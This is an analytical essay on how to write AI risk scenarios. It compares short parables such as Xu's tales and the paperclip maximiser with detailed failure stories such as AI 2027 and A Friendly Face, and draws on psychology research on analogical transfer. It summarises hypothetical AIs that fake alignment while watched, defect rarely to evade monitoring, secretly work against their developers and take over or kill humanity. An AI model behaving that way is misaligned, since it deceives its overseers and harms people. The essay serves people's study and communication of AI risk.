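# Choosing the format of AI risk scenarios: memorable parables or detailed failure stories

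## What the two formats are and what each is for

An AI risk scenario describes a possible future in which the development of artificial intelligence goes badly. People who worry about AI have written scenarios ranging from parables to detailed failure stories. Parables are short, openly unrealistic stories that each carry one general lesson, the moral. Detailed failure stories trace over many thousands of words how AI development leads to catastrophe, and their writers aim for realism in every step. Anyone who writes, commissions or judges a scenario has to pick a point on this range with little direct evidence. Psychologists have often compared stories with essays, arguments or statistics, but rarely parables with detailed stories.

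The alignment researcher Mark Xu published nine parables in 2021 as *Less Realistic Tales of Doom*. In one of them, "Stealth Mode", a company trains an AI research assistant, realizes it can earn more by using the assistant in-house than by selling it, and quickly builds several more generations. By about the fifth generation, AI systems run nearly the whole company, which sets up shell corporations, researches molecular nanotechnology and takes over the world. Xu's moral is that companies with good information security may earn more by deploying AI internally than by selling it, and that this might lead to a fast takeoff (rapid progress from roughly human-level AI to AI far more capable than people).

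*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, is a detailed failure story. It opens in mid-2025 with clumsy AI agents that people ask to order burritos. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its models for AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without that help. In early 2027 China steals the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of Agent-2. By September OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, and Agent-4 is secretly working against the company. A whistleblower leaks the warning signs to the New York Times in October, and an oversight committee votes 6–4 to carry on. An arms buildup follows, then a sham treaty between the American and Chinese AIs, then a robot economy that covers prairies and ice caps. In mid-2030 the AI releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone. In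 an alternative ending, which branches off at the committee vote, the company slows down.

The two stories share a mechanism, since OpenBrain also keeps its best models to itself and uses them to build better ones. The long version adds who does what, in which month, and why nobody stops it. Much of this is incidental detail, meaning names, dates or events that the writer could change without affecting the core claim, the part that must be true for the warning to hold. For example, the vote could be 7–3 instead of 6–4. The core claim includes AI's ability to speed up AI research as much as the story describes, because the warning depends on it.

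### Terms the stories rely on

Most scenarios assume a small vocabulary.

- Misalignment is an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend.
- Outer misalignment is the case where the developers specify the wrong goal and the system pursues it, like a djinn granting the exact words of a wish.
- Inner misalignment is the case where the specified goal is acceptable but training leaves the system with a different one.
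- Deceptive alignment is good behaviour from a misaligned system that behaves well, while people are watching, in order to protect its own goals.
- Takeoff is the stretch between AI that roughly matches people and AI far beyond them. Fast usually means months or a very few years, slow means many years or decades, and writers draw the line in different places.
- Takeover is AI systems gaining a control over the world's affairs that people cannot take back.

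In *AI 2027*, AI progresses from superhuman coding in March to superintelligence in December of the same year. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, gave a median estimate of two years for a similar stretch, with a tail of ten years or more, in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026).

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts the conventional picture of takeover, in which AI systems rapidly seize control, with newer scenarios of gradual disempowerment, in which many smaller disruptions add up. Policy documents tend to prefer the phrase "loss of control", but *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found no agreed meaning for it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves open the possibility of regaining control, while the International AI Safety Report describes a situation with no clear path to regaining it. People arguing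 about whether a scenario is realistic can therefore disagree about what kind of outcome it describes.

### Xu's nine parables and the case for them

Xu wrote unrealistic tales because realistic ones "must weave together many political, technical, and economic considerations into a single story", which gives the reader a concrete projection but leaves out less probable routes to disaster. The complaint is about coverage, the share of possible routes to a bad outcome that a scenario or set of scenarios represents. A long story follows a single sequence of events, usually choosing a likely one at each step, so it omits individually improbable routes even if together they account for much of the risk.

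Xu's remedy was to give each route its own story, between about 60 and 130 words long, and to ask readers to treat the results as fables. Each isolates one mechanism:

- Simultaneous betrayal ("Mayan Calendar"): AIs that only seem aligned all turn on people at the start of 2100, a date obvious enough that they need no messages to agree on it.
- Internal deployment ("Stealth Mode").
- A steep learning curve ("Steeper Curve"): a model left to train overnight passes the whole of human knowledge at around 2am.
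- Commitment races ("Precommitment Races"): two agents each vow to destroy the universe unless they get a fair bargain, and they define fairness differently.
- Rare defection ("One Billion Year Plan"): closely monitored AIs do best by betraying people with a tiny probability, so the betrayal comes after a billion years of trust.
- Compounding progress ("Hardware Convergence"): a better chip and a better architecture arrive together, and a model 100 times as powerful as the last goes into use with a flaw nobody detected.
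- Persuasion ("Memetic Warfare"): AI persuasion tools bind most of humanity to permanently warring factions.
- Treaty failure ("Arms Race"): countries secretly break a ban on military AI because they suspect others of breaking it.
- Conquest ("Totalitarian Lock-In"): one state uses its AI to subdue all the rest.

In at least two of these, "Memetic Warfare" and "Totalitarian Lock-In", the AI does what its owners want. A detailed failure story about a misaligned AI has little room for such cases. A set of parables can cover each one in a paragraph, and readers of Xu's post soon added more. One described an AI that faithfully carries out the considered wishes of the majority and fills the universe with sports and religion. Its moral is that you, personally, may not be "aligned". Extending *AI 2027* takes far more work. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story's main events to 2028 or 2029 would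 have been a lot of work, so the team mostly left them where they were.

Compression can make a parable unclear or misleading. One reader of "Stealth Mode" asked whether it was a tale of doom at all, and saw the point only on a second reading. "Arms Race" has a subtler problem, because readers could easily mistake an incidental detail for its lesson. Xu writes, without elaborating, that it was nearly impossible to monitor whether a country was building AI. In *AI 2027*, diplomats facing the same question reason that major datacenters are hard to miss and that nuclear treaties offer a starting point. Xu's moral, that the chance of cheating depends on enforcement, holds either way, but a reader could come away believing that nobody can monitor an AI treaty. Detailed stories carry this risk too, but they have room to argue the point.

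### What "format" runs together

So far this report has used "short" to describe scenarios that are brief, sparse, unrealistic, illustrative, and one of several. A scenario can have some of these properties without the others, and much of the argument about format is about only one of them.

The stories vary in length. LessWrong's *Parables & Fables*, an index page on a forum where many of them appeared, lists works that take 5 to 14 minutes to read, while one of Xu's takes well under a minute. A single story can also exist at two lengths. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, is about 6,000 words long and has a summary of about 700.

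A short scenario can also contain many details. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) opens with a scenario that an American government programme presented to insurers. A car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11:00 a.m. on 19 September 2023. In fewer than 200 words, the text gives GPS coordinates, 15,000 curies of caesium-137, 100 pounds of TNT and the wind speed. It is hardly longer than one of Xu's tales and, line for line, more specific than most of *AI 2027*.

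Realism is the hardest of these properties to define, because it can mean either being believable or resembling real events, and the two can conflict. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares devoted the middle part of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to a story about an AI named Sable. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, from the book's online supplement, they call it "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They expect the true future to be full of odd, contingent events that would be hard to believe in a story, so they left such events out. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that they also chose an especially slow and comprehensible course among the plausible ones.

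Lifland ran into the same difficulty in forecasting. If some extreme event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome for the month will never include it, yet the chance of it happening at least once in five years is 1 − 0.97⁶⁰, or about 84%. The resulting story is probably too calm, even though every step is believable. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* may have this problem, and adds that including more wild events would have given critics more to criticize.

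The video channel AI in Context adjusted several of these properties at once when it retold the Sable story. The channel explains in its notes that it cut plot points to fit the story and the book's core arguments into 40 minutes. It also made Sable more like current AI systems. The video is less detailed than the book and arguably more realistic.

Scenarios also differ in what their writers present them as. The stated goal of *AI 2027* is "predictive accuracy". The supplement's *Resources for Part II* states that the Sable story "isn't a prediction". *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a long scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported it as a prescription. A story's prose need not reveal which label applies. The Atlanta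 bomb story reads like a news report, and only its date, which was already past in a data call for 2024, rules out a forecast.

A scenario can also stand alone or belong to a set. *Advanced AI possible futures* has five core scenarios and ten endings, which its writers built by varying how fast AI progresses and how far one actor dominates it. *AI 2027* has two endings, partly because its writers feared that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that ten stories, or a hundred, would have been more convincing than their one, but say they lacked the time and space.

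| Work | Length | Detail | Realism | Offered as | Alone or in a set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu's tales | 60–130 words each | sparse | openly low | fables with morals | nine |
| Atlanta bomb, in Carpenter and colleagues | under 200 words | extremely dense | high | an exercise in estimating losses | alone |
| Sable story, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | one part of a three-part book | dense, though simplified | plausible steps, tidier than life | illustration | alone |
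| *AI 2027* | many thousands of words | dense, month by month | as high as the writers could manage | forecast | one story, two endings |
| *AI 2040* | long | dense | "plausible enough to aim for" | recommendation | alone |

Almost nobody writes AI scenarios that are both short and densely realistic, as the insurers' text is, so one corner of the table is nearly empty. Nothing about the subject prevents such scenarios.

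### Why there were so few detailed stories

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, was once asked why so little had been written about how, concretely, AI leads to catastrophe. He guessed at several reasons. Any concrete story is almost certainly wrong, so people retreat to vaguer ones that may describe reality better. It is unclear what to do with a concrete story once it is written; it is something of a public good, and most people have a more specific plan that excites them more. Any story written in a reasonable time will look obviously wrong to somebody with the right background, which is demoralising, particularly if others then use the error to undermine the writer's whole view. Writing these stories is also slow and hard. Finally, many of the people keenest on futurism expected a very fast takeoff, which leaves less to narrate.

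Later stories fit that last guess. *Are there any detailed example stories of what unaligned AGI would look like?* summarises seven popular ones, two of them by Christiano, and classes all but Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* as slow takeoffs. Seven stories picked for popularity are weak evidence, but slow takeoffs do give a writer more material.

Concrete scenarios were still scarce in 2025, when Stix and colleagues drew just 12 loss-of-control scenarios from an extensive literature review, although including gradual disempowerment would have raised the count. Lifland said the team wrote *AI 2027* because people said that this or that could happen without playing it through, which is close to Christiano's diagnosis. Christiano was also right about the errors. Critics found faults in the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, and Lifland accepted several of the criticisms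 and changed the model, but rejected the charge that the exercise had little value.

*AI Fables* (2023), a forum post by a fiction writer, calls for more short parables. It starts from a list of messages that Holden Karnofsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, wanted people to spread, such as "We're not ready for this." The post treats these as conclusions and asks instead for stories about smaller ideas that help readers reach their own. For example, it includes instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals would lead an AI to the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources, but excludes the claim that alignment research is great.

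Part of the motive was a dislike of propaganda. The better reason, given in a footnote, is that the author was unsure how likely extinction is but much surer that the concepts were worth understanding.

A writer in that position can still write an honest parable, because showing how a mechanism works doesn't commit the writer to a probability. Most of Xu's morals are similarly modest and often use the word "might", though "Even if alignment is solved, bad actors can still cause catastrophe" is closer to an overall conclusion. In the comments under *AI Fables*, someone running a project at the AI Safety Camp described the opposite aim, which was to lay out a complete chain of events from roughly today to catastrophe.

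### Five purposes and what success would look like

Neither aim is better in general, because scenarios serve different purposes. One purpose is to teach a mechanism. A scenario has done this if a reader can later spot the mechanism in a case that looks nothing like the story, which psychologists call analogical transfer. Praise from experts is weaker evidence, because they already know which ideas to look for and an ordinary reader does not. For example, the judges quoted in *AI Fables Writing Contest Winners* admired "Mirror, Mirror" for exploring interpretability errors, which are mistakes in reading what goes on inside a model.

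Raising concern is a different purpose. Lifland says that a scenario feels more pressing than an abstract argument and is easier to read to the end, and *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) reports that millions read *AI 2027*, including Vice President Vance. These facts show reach, but success would mean that readers worry more about the core claim and still do after they have forgotten the details or the details have proved wrong. Some readers of *AI 2027* focused on the year in its title more than its writers had expected. Nobody knows how many minds a 700-word version would have changed.

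When a scenario is used for planning, it hardly matters whether anyone believes it will happen. Insurers could estimate the losses from the Atlanta bomb without thinking it likely. Carpenter and colleagues want to do the same for AI, with one group writing detailed catastrophes and a separate group of underwriters assigning them probabilities and costs. Once someone has imagined an event, others can start to price it. Such a scenario succeeds if planners find a gap they would otherwise have missed, and the writer may be the first to find one. The *AI 2027* team tried for some time to write a good ending that did not depend on solving alignment within a few months, but they could not make the geopolitics believable and counted that failure as a finding.

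Forecasting is a use for detailed failure stories, not parables, and it has the strictest standard because events eventually show whether a forecast was right. *AI 2027* cites a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, which got many things wrong but anticipated chip export controls and $100 million training runs. A fair assessment has to count the errors as well as the correct predictions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts exploratory scenarios with explicit assumptions but objects to presenting them as established forecasts. It asks for separate evidence on what starts a failure, what spreads it, what limits it and what would make recovery impossible.

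The remaining purpose is to expose a weak argument. Yudkowsky and Soares invite anyone unpersuaded by Sable to write an equally detailed story in which things go well. In their experience, such stories rely on an AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. The exercise works when the writer reaches a step they can't explain, and it can expose pessimists' weak arguments as readily as optimists'.

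A story cannot replace evidence for the steps it fills in. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers parables and a fictional scenario instead of data. They point to a chapter with an 800-word dialogue between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI named Mink, and in their view effectively no empirical research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their supplement that their case rests on the arguments in Part I, not on the story's details. If so, critics would do best to address those arguments, and the story about Sable is not enough reason to accept the book's conclusion.

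## Writing a parable that teaches one mechanism

A parable succeeds only if readers later recognise its mechanism elsewhere, so the writer chooses the moral first and builds the plot from it. A workable procedure has five steps.

1. Write the moral as one sentence that a sensible person could dispute. "AI is dangerous" gives a plot nothing to demonstrate. "An AI can do well in training for reasons that stop applying afterwards" does.
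2. Pick a setting whose rules the reader already knows, such as an inn or a farm, so that no words go on explaining it.
3. Match each element to its counterpart in AI: the developers, the training, the goal the system ends up with, the change that exposes the problem.
4. Cut whatever has no counterpart, however charming.
5. Give the story to a few people who know nothing about the subject and ask them what it teaches, before telling them.

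These are rules of craft rather than research findings, but psychologists have long studied analogical transfer, which the rules aim to produce. Their results support some of the steps and complicate others.

### The general and the tumour

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour also kill the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays harm neither.

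Some of the students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, all mined so that small groups can pass but a large force would set off the explosives. The general splits the army, sends each group down a different road and has them all arrive at once. The doctor can likewise aim many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Soldiers and rays have little in common on the surface, so a student who uses the story to solve the doctor's problem has transferred the structure of the solution.

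In *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer* (1989), Catrambone and Holyoak used the same puzzle to test the effect of using more than one story. The first six rows of the table come from the 1980 experiments and the rest from the 1989 ones.

| Before the tumour problem, students had | Hint that a story might help? | Found the converging rays |
|---|---|---|
| no story | – | 8% |
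| the fortress story, free to reread | yes | 76% |
| the fortress story, memorised with two irrelevant ones | yes | 92% |
| the same | no | 20% |
| the fortress story, memorised alone | no | 41% |
| the same, after a second attempt | yes, at the second attempt | 76% |
| two matching stories, summarised | no | 16% |
| two matching stories, summarised and compared | no | 47% |
| the same, with half an hour of unrelated work in between | no | 11% |
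| the same, with a week in between | no | 7% |
| three matching examples and pointed questions, with a week in between | no | 74% |

The drop from 92% with a hint to 20% without one should worry anyone who writes parables. Both groups had memorised the fortress story a few minutes earlier and recalled it about equally well, remembering 32 and 34 of its 43 propositions. One group also read a sentence saying that an earlier story might give them a hint. Gick and Holyoak think that probably only one of the 15 people who didn't get that sentence noticed the connection and used it. The groups were small, and the figure without a hint was higher when students had only one story to think about, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but there is little doubt that the hint helped. Bauernschmidt replicated the advantage of a hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*. In *Surface and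 structural similarity in analogical transfer*, Holyoak and Koh (1987) put the typical solution rates at about 10% with no story, 30% with a story and 75% with a story and a hint.

A reader can remember a parable nearly word for word and still not think of it when it applies. Stating the moral seems to do little on its own to fix this. In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) tried adding a statement of the underlying principle to a single story, and also tried adding a diagram of it, without notable success. The same statements and diagrams helped a great deal when readers had two stories.

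Two stories are not enough either unless the reader compares them. In the 1989 study, students who read and summarised two matching stories did no better unprompted than students who had read one, while those who also wrote down how the stories were alike did about three times as well. That benefit disappeared after half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire. Waiting a week made results only slightly worse, so Catrambone and Holyoak blamed the change of context more than the passage of time. This is a problem for AI parables, because readers will almost always meet the real mechanism in a different context, perhaps in a news report months later.

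A much more intensive treatment did produce transfer that lasted the week. Students worked through three examples and answered detailed questions about the goal, the obstacle and the method in each. They also saw model answers, and the new wording of the tumour problem stressed that the rays arrive all at once. Only 23 people took part, and the design can't separate the effect of the third example from that of the questions. But the result does show that short stories can produce lasting transfer if the writer adds explicit teaching.

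A writer should therefore state the moral, tell at least two stories that share it, and ask a question that makes the reader compare them. Mark Xu does only the first of these in his nine tales. Each tale has its own moral, so the reader gets one example of each mechanism and no practice with any of them.

Every story in these experiments was short, and the researchers compared it with no story, an irrelevant story or a second story, never with a detailed account of the same mechanism. The students were also given a puzzle with a known answer rather than asked to judge a risk. A detailed failure story might do worse at transfer because its details could obscure the mechanism, but it could do better if they resemble the new case. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) note in *Reviving inert knowledge* that people are mostly reminded of past cases by surface likeness, such as similar characters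 and settings. Holyoak and Koh saw how much this can matter when they gave students a problem about lasers, which are much more like the tumour problem's X-rays than soldiers are. The students had to use the lasers to mend the filament of a sealed lightbulb without breaking the glass. With no hint, 81% of those who had met the tumour problem in a textbook three to seven days earlier found the converging solution, against 10% of those whose textbooks left the problem out.

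A story about a company, a model and a leaked memo resembles the news that should remind readers of it more closely than a story about a king does. That counts against the second step of the procedure, at least if writers take "a setting the reader already understands" to mean a fairy-tale setting. One solution is to write two stories, with the first set in an everyday place and the second inside an AI company.

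### What else comes across with the lesson

A story can also have effects its writer didn't intend. Gick and Holyoak found that the fortress story narrowed people's thinking as well as guiding it. Students who read it offered an average of 1.17 other solutions, compared with 2.12 for students who read no story. Only 2% of those who read it suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 28% of those who didn't. One student told Gick and Holyoak that liking the converging rays made it hard to think of alternatives. A reader with one vivid picture of how AI goes wrong may be similarly slow to think of a second, and a single parable is especially likely to have this effect.

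People can also carry a mistake from one problem to another. In another of the 1980 experiments, students had to solve the general's problem themselves, and some proposed sending small groups down one road, one after another. When these students turned to the tumour problem, 42% suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with 14% of the rest, although this would harm tumour and healthy tissue alike.

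A parable has to match the AI case in how its characters get into trouble as well as in how it ends, or it can teach poorly. Gick and Holyoak wrote a second version in which the general splits up the army in exactly the same way, but to put on an impressive parade for a dictator. Only 49% of its readers found the converging-rays solution, compared with 76% of those who read the attack version.

Readers don't reliably separate the useful parts from the useless ones either. All 27 students recalled the same three propositions from the fortress story. Two were about the roads running outward like spokes, which the solution needs. The third was that a king ruled the country, which has no counterpart in the tumour problem. When Catrambone and Holyoak asked people to compare two stories without guidance, many wrote about themes such as the hero who saved the day. Other readers draw lessons that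 are too abstract. One student took from the fortress story only that it "showed a unique way to attack a problem", which is true but doesn't help treat the tumour.

### The paperclip maximizer

The best-known AI parable, the paperclip maximiser, shows how far the lesson readers draw can drift from the original one. Bostrom (2003) uses it twice within a few pages of *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, first in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies. He argues that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives, so one could have a completely arbitrary goal, "such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and resist any attempt to change it. He doesn't say in this passage where the goal came from. His point is that great intelligence does not bring sensible goals with it. Bostrom (2012) later generalised this claim in *The Superintelligent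 Will* as the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

The second time Bostrom mentions the paperclips, he gives a cause. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the AI's goal system, and the AI turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Two sentences later, he advises us to be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, "because we might get it".

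In the popular version of the paperclip parable, somebody tells an AI to make paperclips and it obeys too well. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* treats this as a misreading. According to the page, Eliezer Yudkowsky has since stated that the example was originally about inner misalignment, in which people give the AI some other goal and its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to us. The new name is meant to make the misreading less likely, since nobody would order a universe full of tiny molecular squiggles. Bostrom has stressed that he does not expect the paperclip scenario itself to happen.

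Yudkowsky's complaint about the popular version is fair, but readers had some basis for it in the text. "A big mistake in designing its goal system" could describe either kind of misalignment, and the line about wishes clearly suggests the outer kind. Even the page that corrects the misreading repeats it when explaining why the AI does so much damage. It says that human life, learning and joy "are not specified as goals", which makes the problem sound like a gap in the instructions.

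It is unclear whose intention should count. LessWrong credits Yudkowsky with the first mention, on a mailing list. But the Alignment Forum's copy of *Squiggle Maximizer* records an edit that removed an earlier account, in which the idea came up in conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom around 2003.

According to LessWrong, paperclips were chosen because nobody was likely to build a paperclip-making AI and because they carry little emotional load, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. But paperclips are also an ordinary product, so readers assumed that a customer wanted them, even though the inner-misalignment version of the story has no such customer. Testing the story on a dozen strangers would probably have exposed the problem.

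### Obedient genies

Yudkowsky objects to a whole family of parables on similar grounds. The post *AI Fables* said that tales of djinni and golems already convey outer misalignment, and asked for a fable that conveys inner misalignment. In the comments, Yudkowsky advised writers to avoid "neutral-genie stories", in which the AI does what you asked but not what you wanted. Yudkowsky had written some too, but that was before deep learning took over, when it still seemed possible that people would control an AI's preferences. On this view, developers can't give an AI preferences that will still hold once it becomes much smarter, so the genie story is a warning about a situation that nobody knows how to reach.

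Another commenter disagreed, saying that genie stories matter because they show how important it is to get the wish right. The commenter argued that deep learning had not produced human-level general AI and might never do so, and that even if it did, people might still be able to make such systems want particular things.

The reply mixes the question of whether developers can instil lasting goals with the question of whether a careful wish matters if they can. The first is an empirical question about AI, and no parable can settle it. The commenter is surely right about the second.

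An extract from the web novel *Soul Bound*, posted later in the same thread, shows both the strength of the genre and the weakness Yudkowsky has in mind. A singer named Kafana asks a weak genie for a sausage and gets one on a plate. A stronger genie, Dick, grants the same wish by driving the sausage through her head. She rewords it several times, and whole cities die under falling sausages. Then she tells Dick to read her mind and serve everyone in the way she would most approve of if she understood the full effects. Dick grimaces and does it beautifully. A third genie is stronger still and eager to help, but it will grant only one wish for the whole future of humanity, and every wish she tries goes wrong.

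This is an excellent lesson in how hard it is to state what we want. But Kafana beats Dick only because Dick has to obey. A reader could conclude that alignment only requires finding the right words, when an AI might know exactly what she wants and not care. Dick's grimace is the story's only hint of that possibility.

The moral only needs to acknowledge the parable's assumption that the AI obeys: "Even an AI that does exactly what we ask can ruin us if we ask for the wrong thing." The word "even" marks obedience as a separate problem. A writer can include it without accepting that developers can never control an AI's goals.

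### Parables at the head of an argument

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares open chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with parables, so that a reader meets a mechanism in a story and reads the argument immediately afterwards. This order is sensible because people seldom connect a story with a new problem without a hint, and the rest of the chapter provides one.

It also leaves the book open to Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's charge of offering stories instead of data. They are right that a parable can establish only so much. A conversation between two aliens can show that training could plausibly produce a goal nobody intended, but not how often this happens in real systems. The charge is weaker as an argument against using parables at all, because readers can't weigh the evidence for a mechanism they don't understand. A writer can answer most of the objection by following the parable with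 a real example, preferably on the next page.

### A parable for inner misalignment, drafted and revised

Suppose that a writer takes up the request in *AI Fables*. The moral is that rewarding the right results does not guarantee that a learner will come to want them. Here is a first draft:

> An innkeeper in a cold country took in a girl to mind the hearth. On nights when the fire burned high he gave her a honey cake, and on nights when it burned low he gave her nothing. By her third winter no guest went to bed cold, so the innkeeper handed her the keys and went south for his health. When he came back, in July, she had burned the firewood, the tables, the doors and most of the stairs. The guests had fled. "I only wanted them to sleep well," said the innkeeper. "You should have said so," said the girl, and looked around for something else to burn.

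Most of it maps well enough:

- The innkeeper stands for the developers.
- Guests who sleep well are the intended goal.
- The honey cakes are the reward signal, and the three winters are training.
- The girl's love of a big fire is the goal that the system ends up with.
- The keys are deployment, with more power and less supervision.
- July is a situation unlike anything in training.

The innkeeper's age and poor health have no counterpart, so they can be cut. July also creates a plot hole, because the girl must already have lived through two or three summers at the inn without burning the stairs.

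The draft's worst fault is that it teaches the wrong lesson. The innkeeper wants rested guests but gives cakes for high fires, so the girl's retort is fair. This makes the parable another genie tale about outer misalignment, and it invites the same misreading as the paperclip story. In a corrected version, the innkeeper needs to ask for the right thing and reward it every time. The girl also needs to know what he wants. Otherwise readers will decide that she misunderstood, and that a cleverer girl would have been safe.

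> A mountain innkeeper who opened only in winter took in a girl and told her to see that his guests slept well. Each morning he asked them how they had slept, and if they had slept well he gave her a honey cake. They slept well when the fire burned high. After three winters without a missed cake, he gave her the keys and went travelling. She kept the inn open. When he came back in July, she had burned the firewood, the tables and most of the stairs, and the guests had fled the heat. She told him she had known he wanted them to sleep well, but she liked a big fire.

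This version still has problems. The cakes suggest that an AI works for treats, but a reward in training is a number that the training process uses to adjust the model. Because the girl is human, some readers will blame her behavior on ingratitude. Others will conclude that the innkeeper should have opened in summer too. They may well be right that more varied training helps, but they can't learn from the story how much it helps.

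A second story can repair the first two faults, and the experiments call for one anyway:

> A queen bred hounds to guard her children. Each year she bred from the hounds that had kept the children safest. Wolves were the only danger in that country. Forty years later, a wolf howled across the river while the youngest prince was learning to swim, and every hound left him to chase it.

There are no treats here and no one for readers to call ungrateful. The hounds are a weaker example in one way, because they never understood what the queen wanted, but the girl's "Of course" makes up for this. The writer can then print the moral with a question specific enough to keep readers from discussing heroes: what did the innkeeper and the queen each reward, and what did the girl and the hounds each come to want?

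A few days after people read the parable, the writer can test whether they understood the mechanism by describing a company that trains a coding assistant and rewards it only for programs that really work, then asking what might still go wrong. The question should not mention inns or hounds. If readers answer that the company should have written clearer instructions, they understood the parable as a genie story, and the writer needs to revise it.

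## Writing a detailed failure story

Choosing the moral first suits a parable, but a writer who plans a detailed failure story that way will tend to make every step lead to the disaster, and informed readers will notice. *AI 2027* was instead written forwards from the present and, by its own account, without aiming for any particular ending.

### Writing forwards from the present

The team got some of their material by extending trends. For example, they say that training took 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, and that it takes 4 × 10²⁷ for the fictional Agent-1, 200 times as many as for GPT-4. They also drew on Daniel Kokotajlo's time as a researcher at OpenAI and on about 25 tabletop exercises, war games in which people play the parts of companies and governments. More than 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in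 technical work.

Writers can use trends to estimate how much computing power a company will have in two years, but not to predict whether a president would seize the company. For that, it helps to have watched people argue the question out in many role-playing exercises, although someone playing a president may not act as a real one would.

The team wrote the story up to mid-2025, then continued one period at a time until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. The published version keeps the divisions, with headings such as "Mid 2025: Stumbling Agents". Working forwards makes it harder to add a coincidence just to reach a planned ending. This protection is a little weaker in the second draft because the writers already know where the story can go, but they can also see which early events mattered. Neither draft solves the problem Eli Lifland pointed out, that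 a writer who picks the most likely outcome at every step ends up with too few surprises.

Only the first ending, which the site colours red, came out of this process. The team then wrote a second branch, over several versions, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The two endings therefore differ as forecasts, because the team reached the first by following the story but knew what sort of ending they wanted for the second. Readers who see both could easily take them for equally good guesses.

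Research supplements deal with questions the story depends on, such as what goals future AI agents will have. Footnotes do the same on a smaller scale, and a dozen appear before the "Late 2025" entry. Sceptics can therefore check the reasoning without everyone else having to read it. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the other four authors' content to make it livelier, and they credit him with the fun parts and themselves with the boring ones. Others who commission scenarios could divide the work the same way, since good forecasters are not always good storytellers. The forecasters should still read the final text, in case the rewrite has added new claims.

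The team calls the task impossible and compares it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. They defend attempting it partly by saying that writing out the whole scenario made them notice questions and connections they had missed, or change their minds about how likely something was. Writers get these benefits even if nobody reads the scenario.

### Cheaper ways of working

Few people can run 25 war games, but a small team can write a detailed failure story without them. *A Friendly Face (Another Failure Story)* (von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues, 2023), by a six-person AI Safety Camp project, takes a few thousand words to describe a complete chain of events from about the time it was written to catastrophe.

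In 2026 a company called MegaAI trains a personal assistant, Friendlyface. During training, three AI judges score each of its decisions: one for legality, one for the user's health and one for whether the user would be glad of it in hindsight. The company's safety team can't rule out that Friendlyface is behaving well only until its release. Management gives the team four weeks to prove that it is deceptive, and launches it when they can't. Users love it. It soon starts writing the finance chief's emails, and a year after the launch the board takes suggestions from it that read like commands. Data centres and automated factories go up for reasons that nobody at the company understands. Opponents find that Friendlyface controls their bank accounts. The story stops shortly before the AI gets rid of humanity.

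The team gained a chain in which almost every link has a human motive, and a boardroom scene that explains inner misalignment to a compliance officer, who compares it to a teenage daughter behaving nicely only while someone watches. They gave up most of the numbers and nearly all the politics. They also did something that longer stories often neglect, and printed their assumptions underneath:

- Language models can scale up to human-level general AI.
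- No major technical roadblock gets in the way.
- No effective regulation arrives first.
- Nobody pauses, and competition stays intense.

They call these "by no means certain", so a critic can see what to challenge. One reader of *A Friendly Face* complained that it left out hacking and the AI's own contribution to AI research. *A Friendly Face* credits a comment by Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, for a few extra lines of dialogue among the managers, in which the finance chief points out that earlier versions of Friendlyface developed parts of the current one. Von Wendt's group had already told a different story, *Agentic Mess*, about open-source agents that copy themselves and spread like a virus. Two medium-length stories with different mechanisms may well give better coverage than one twice as long.

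The research group AI Impacts went further in that direction with its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), which collects concrete future histories. Writers draft a story, ask people what is unrealistic about it, and revise it, repeating the process until few objections remain. At a two-day online workshop, participants read one another's drafts and challenged the implausible parts. The group's sample questions are useful for any draft. One is "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" Another is a request for more detail about why and how twenty nations in a story all promise not to build a certain kind of AI.

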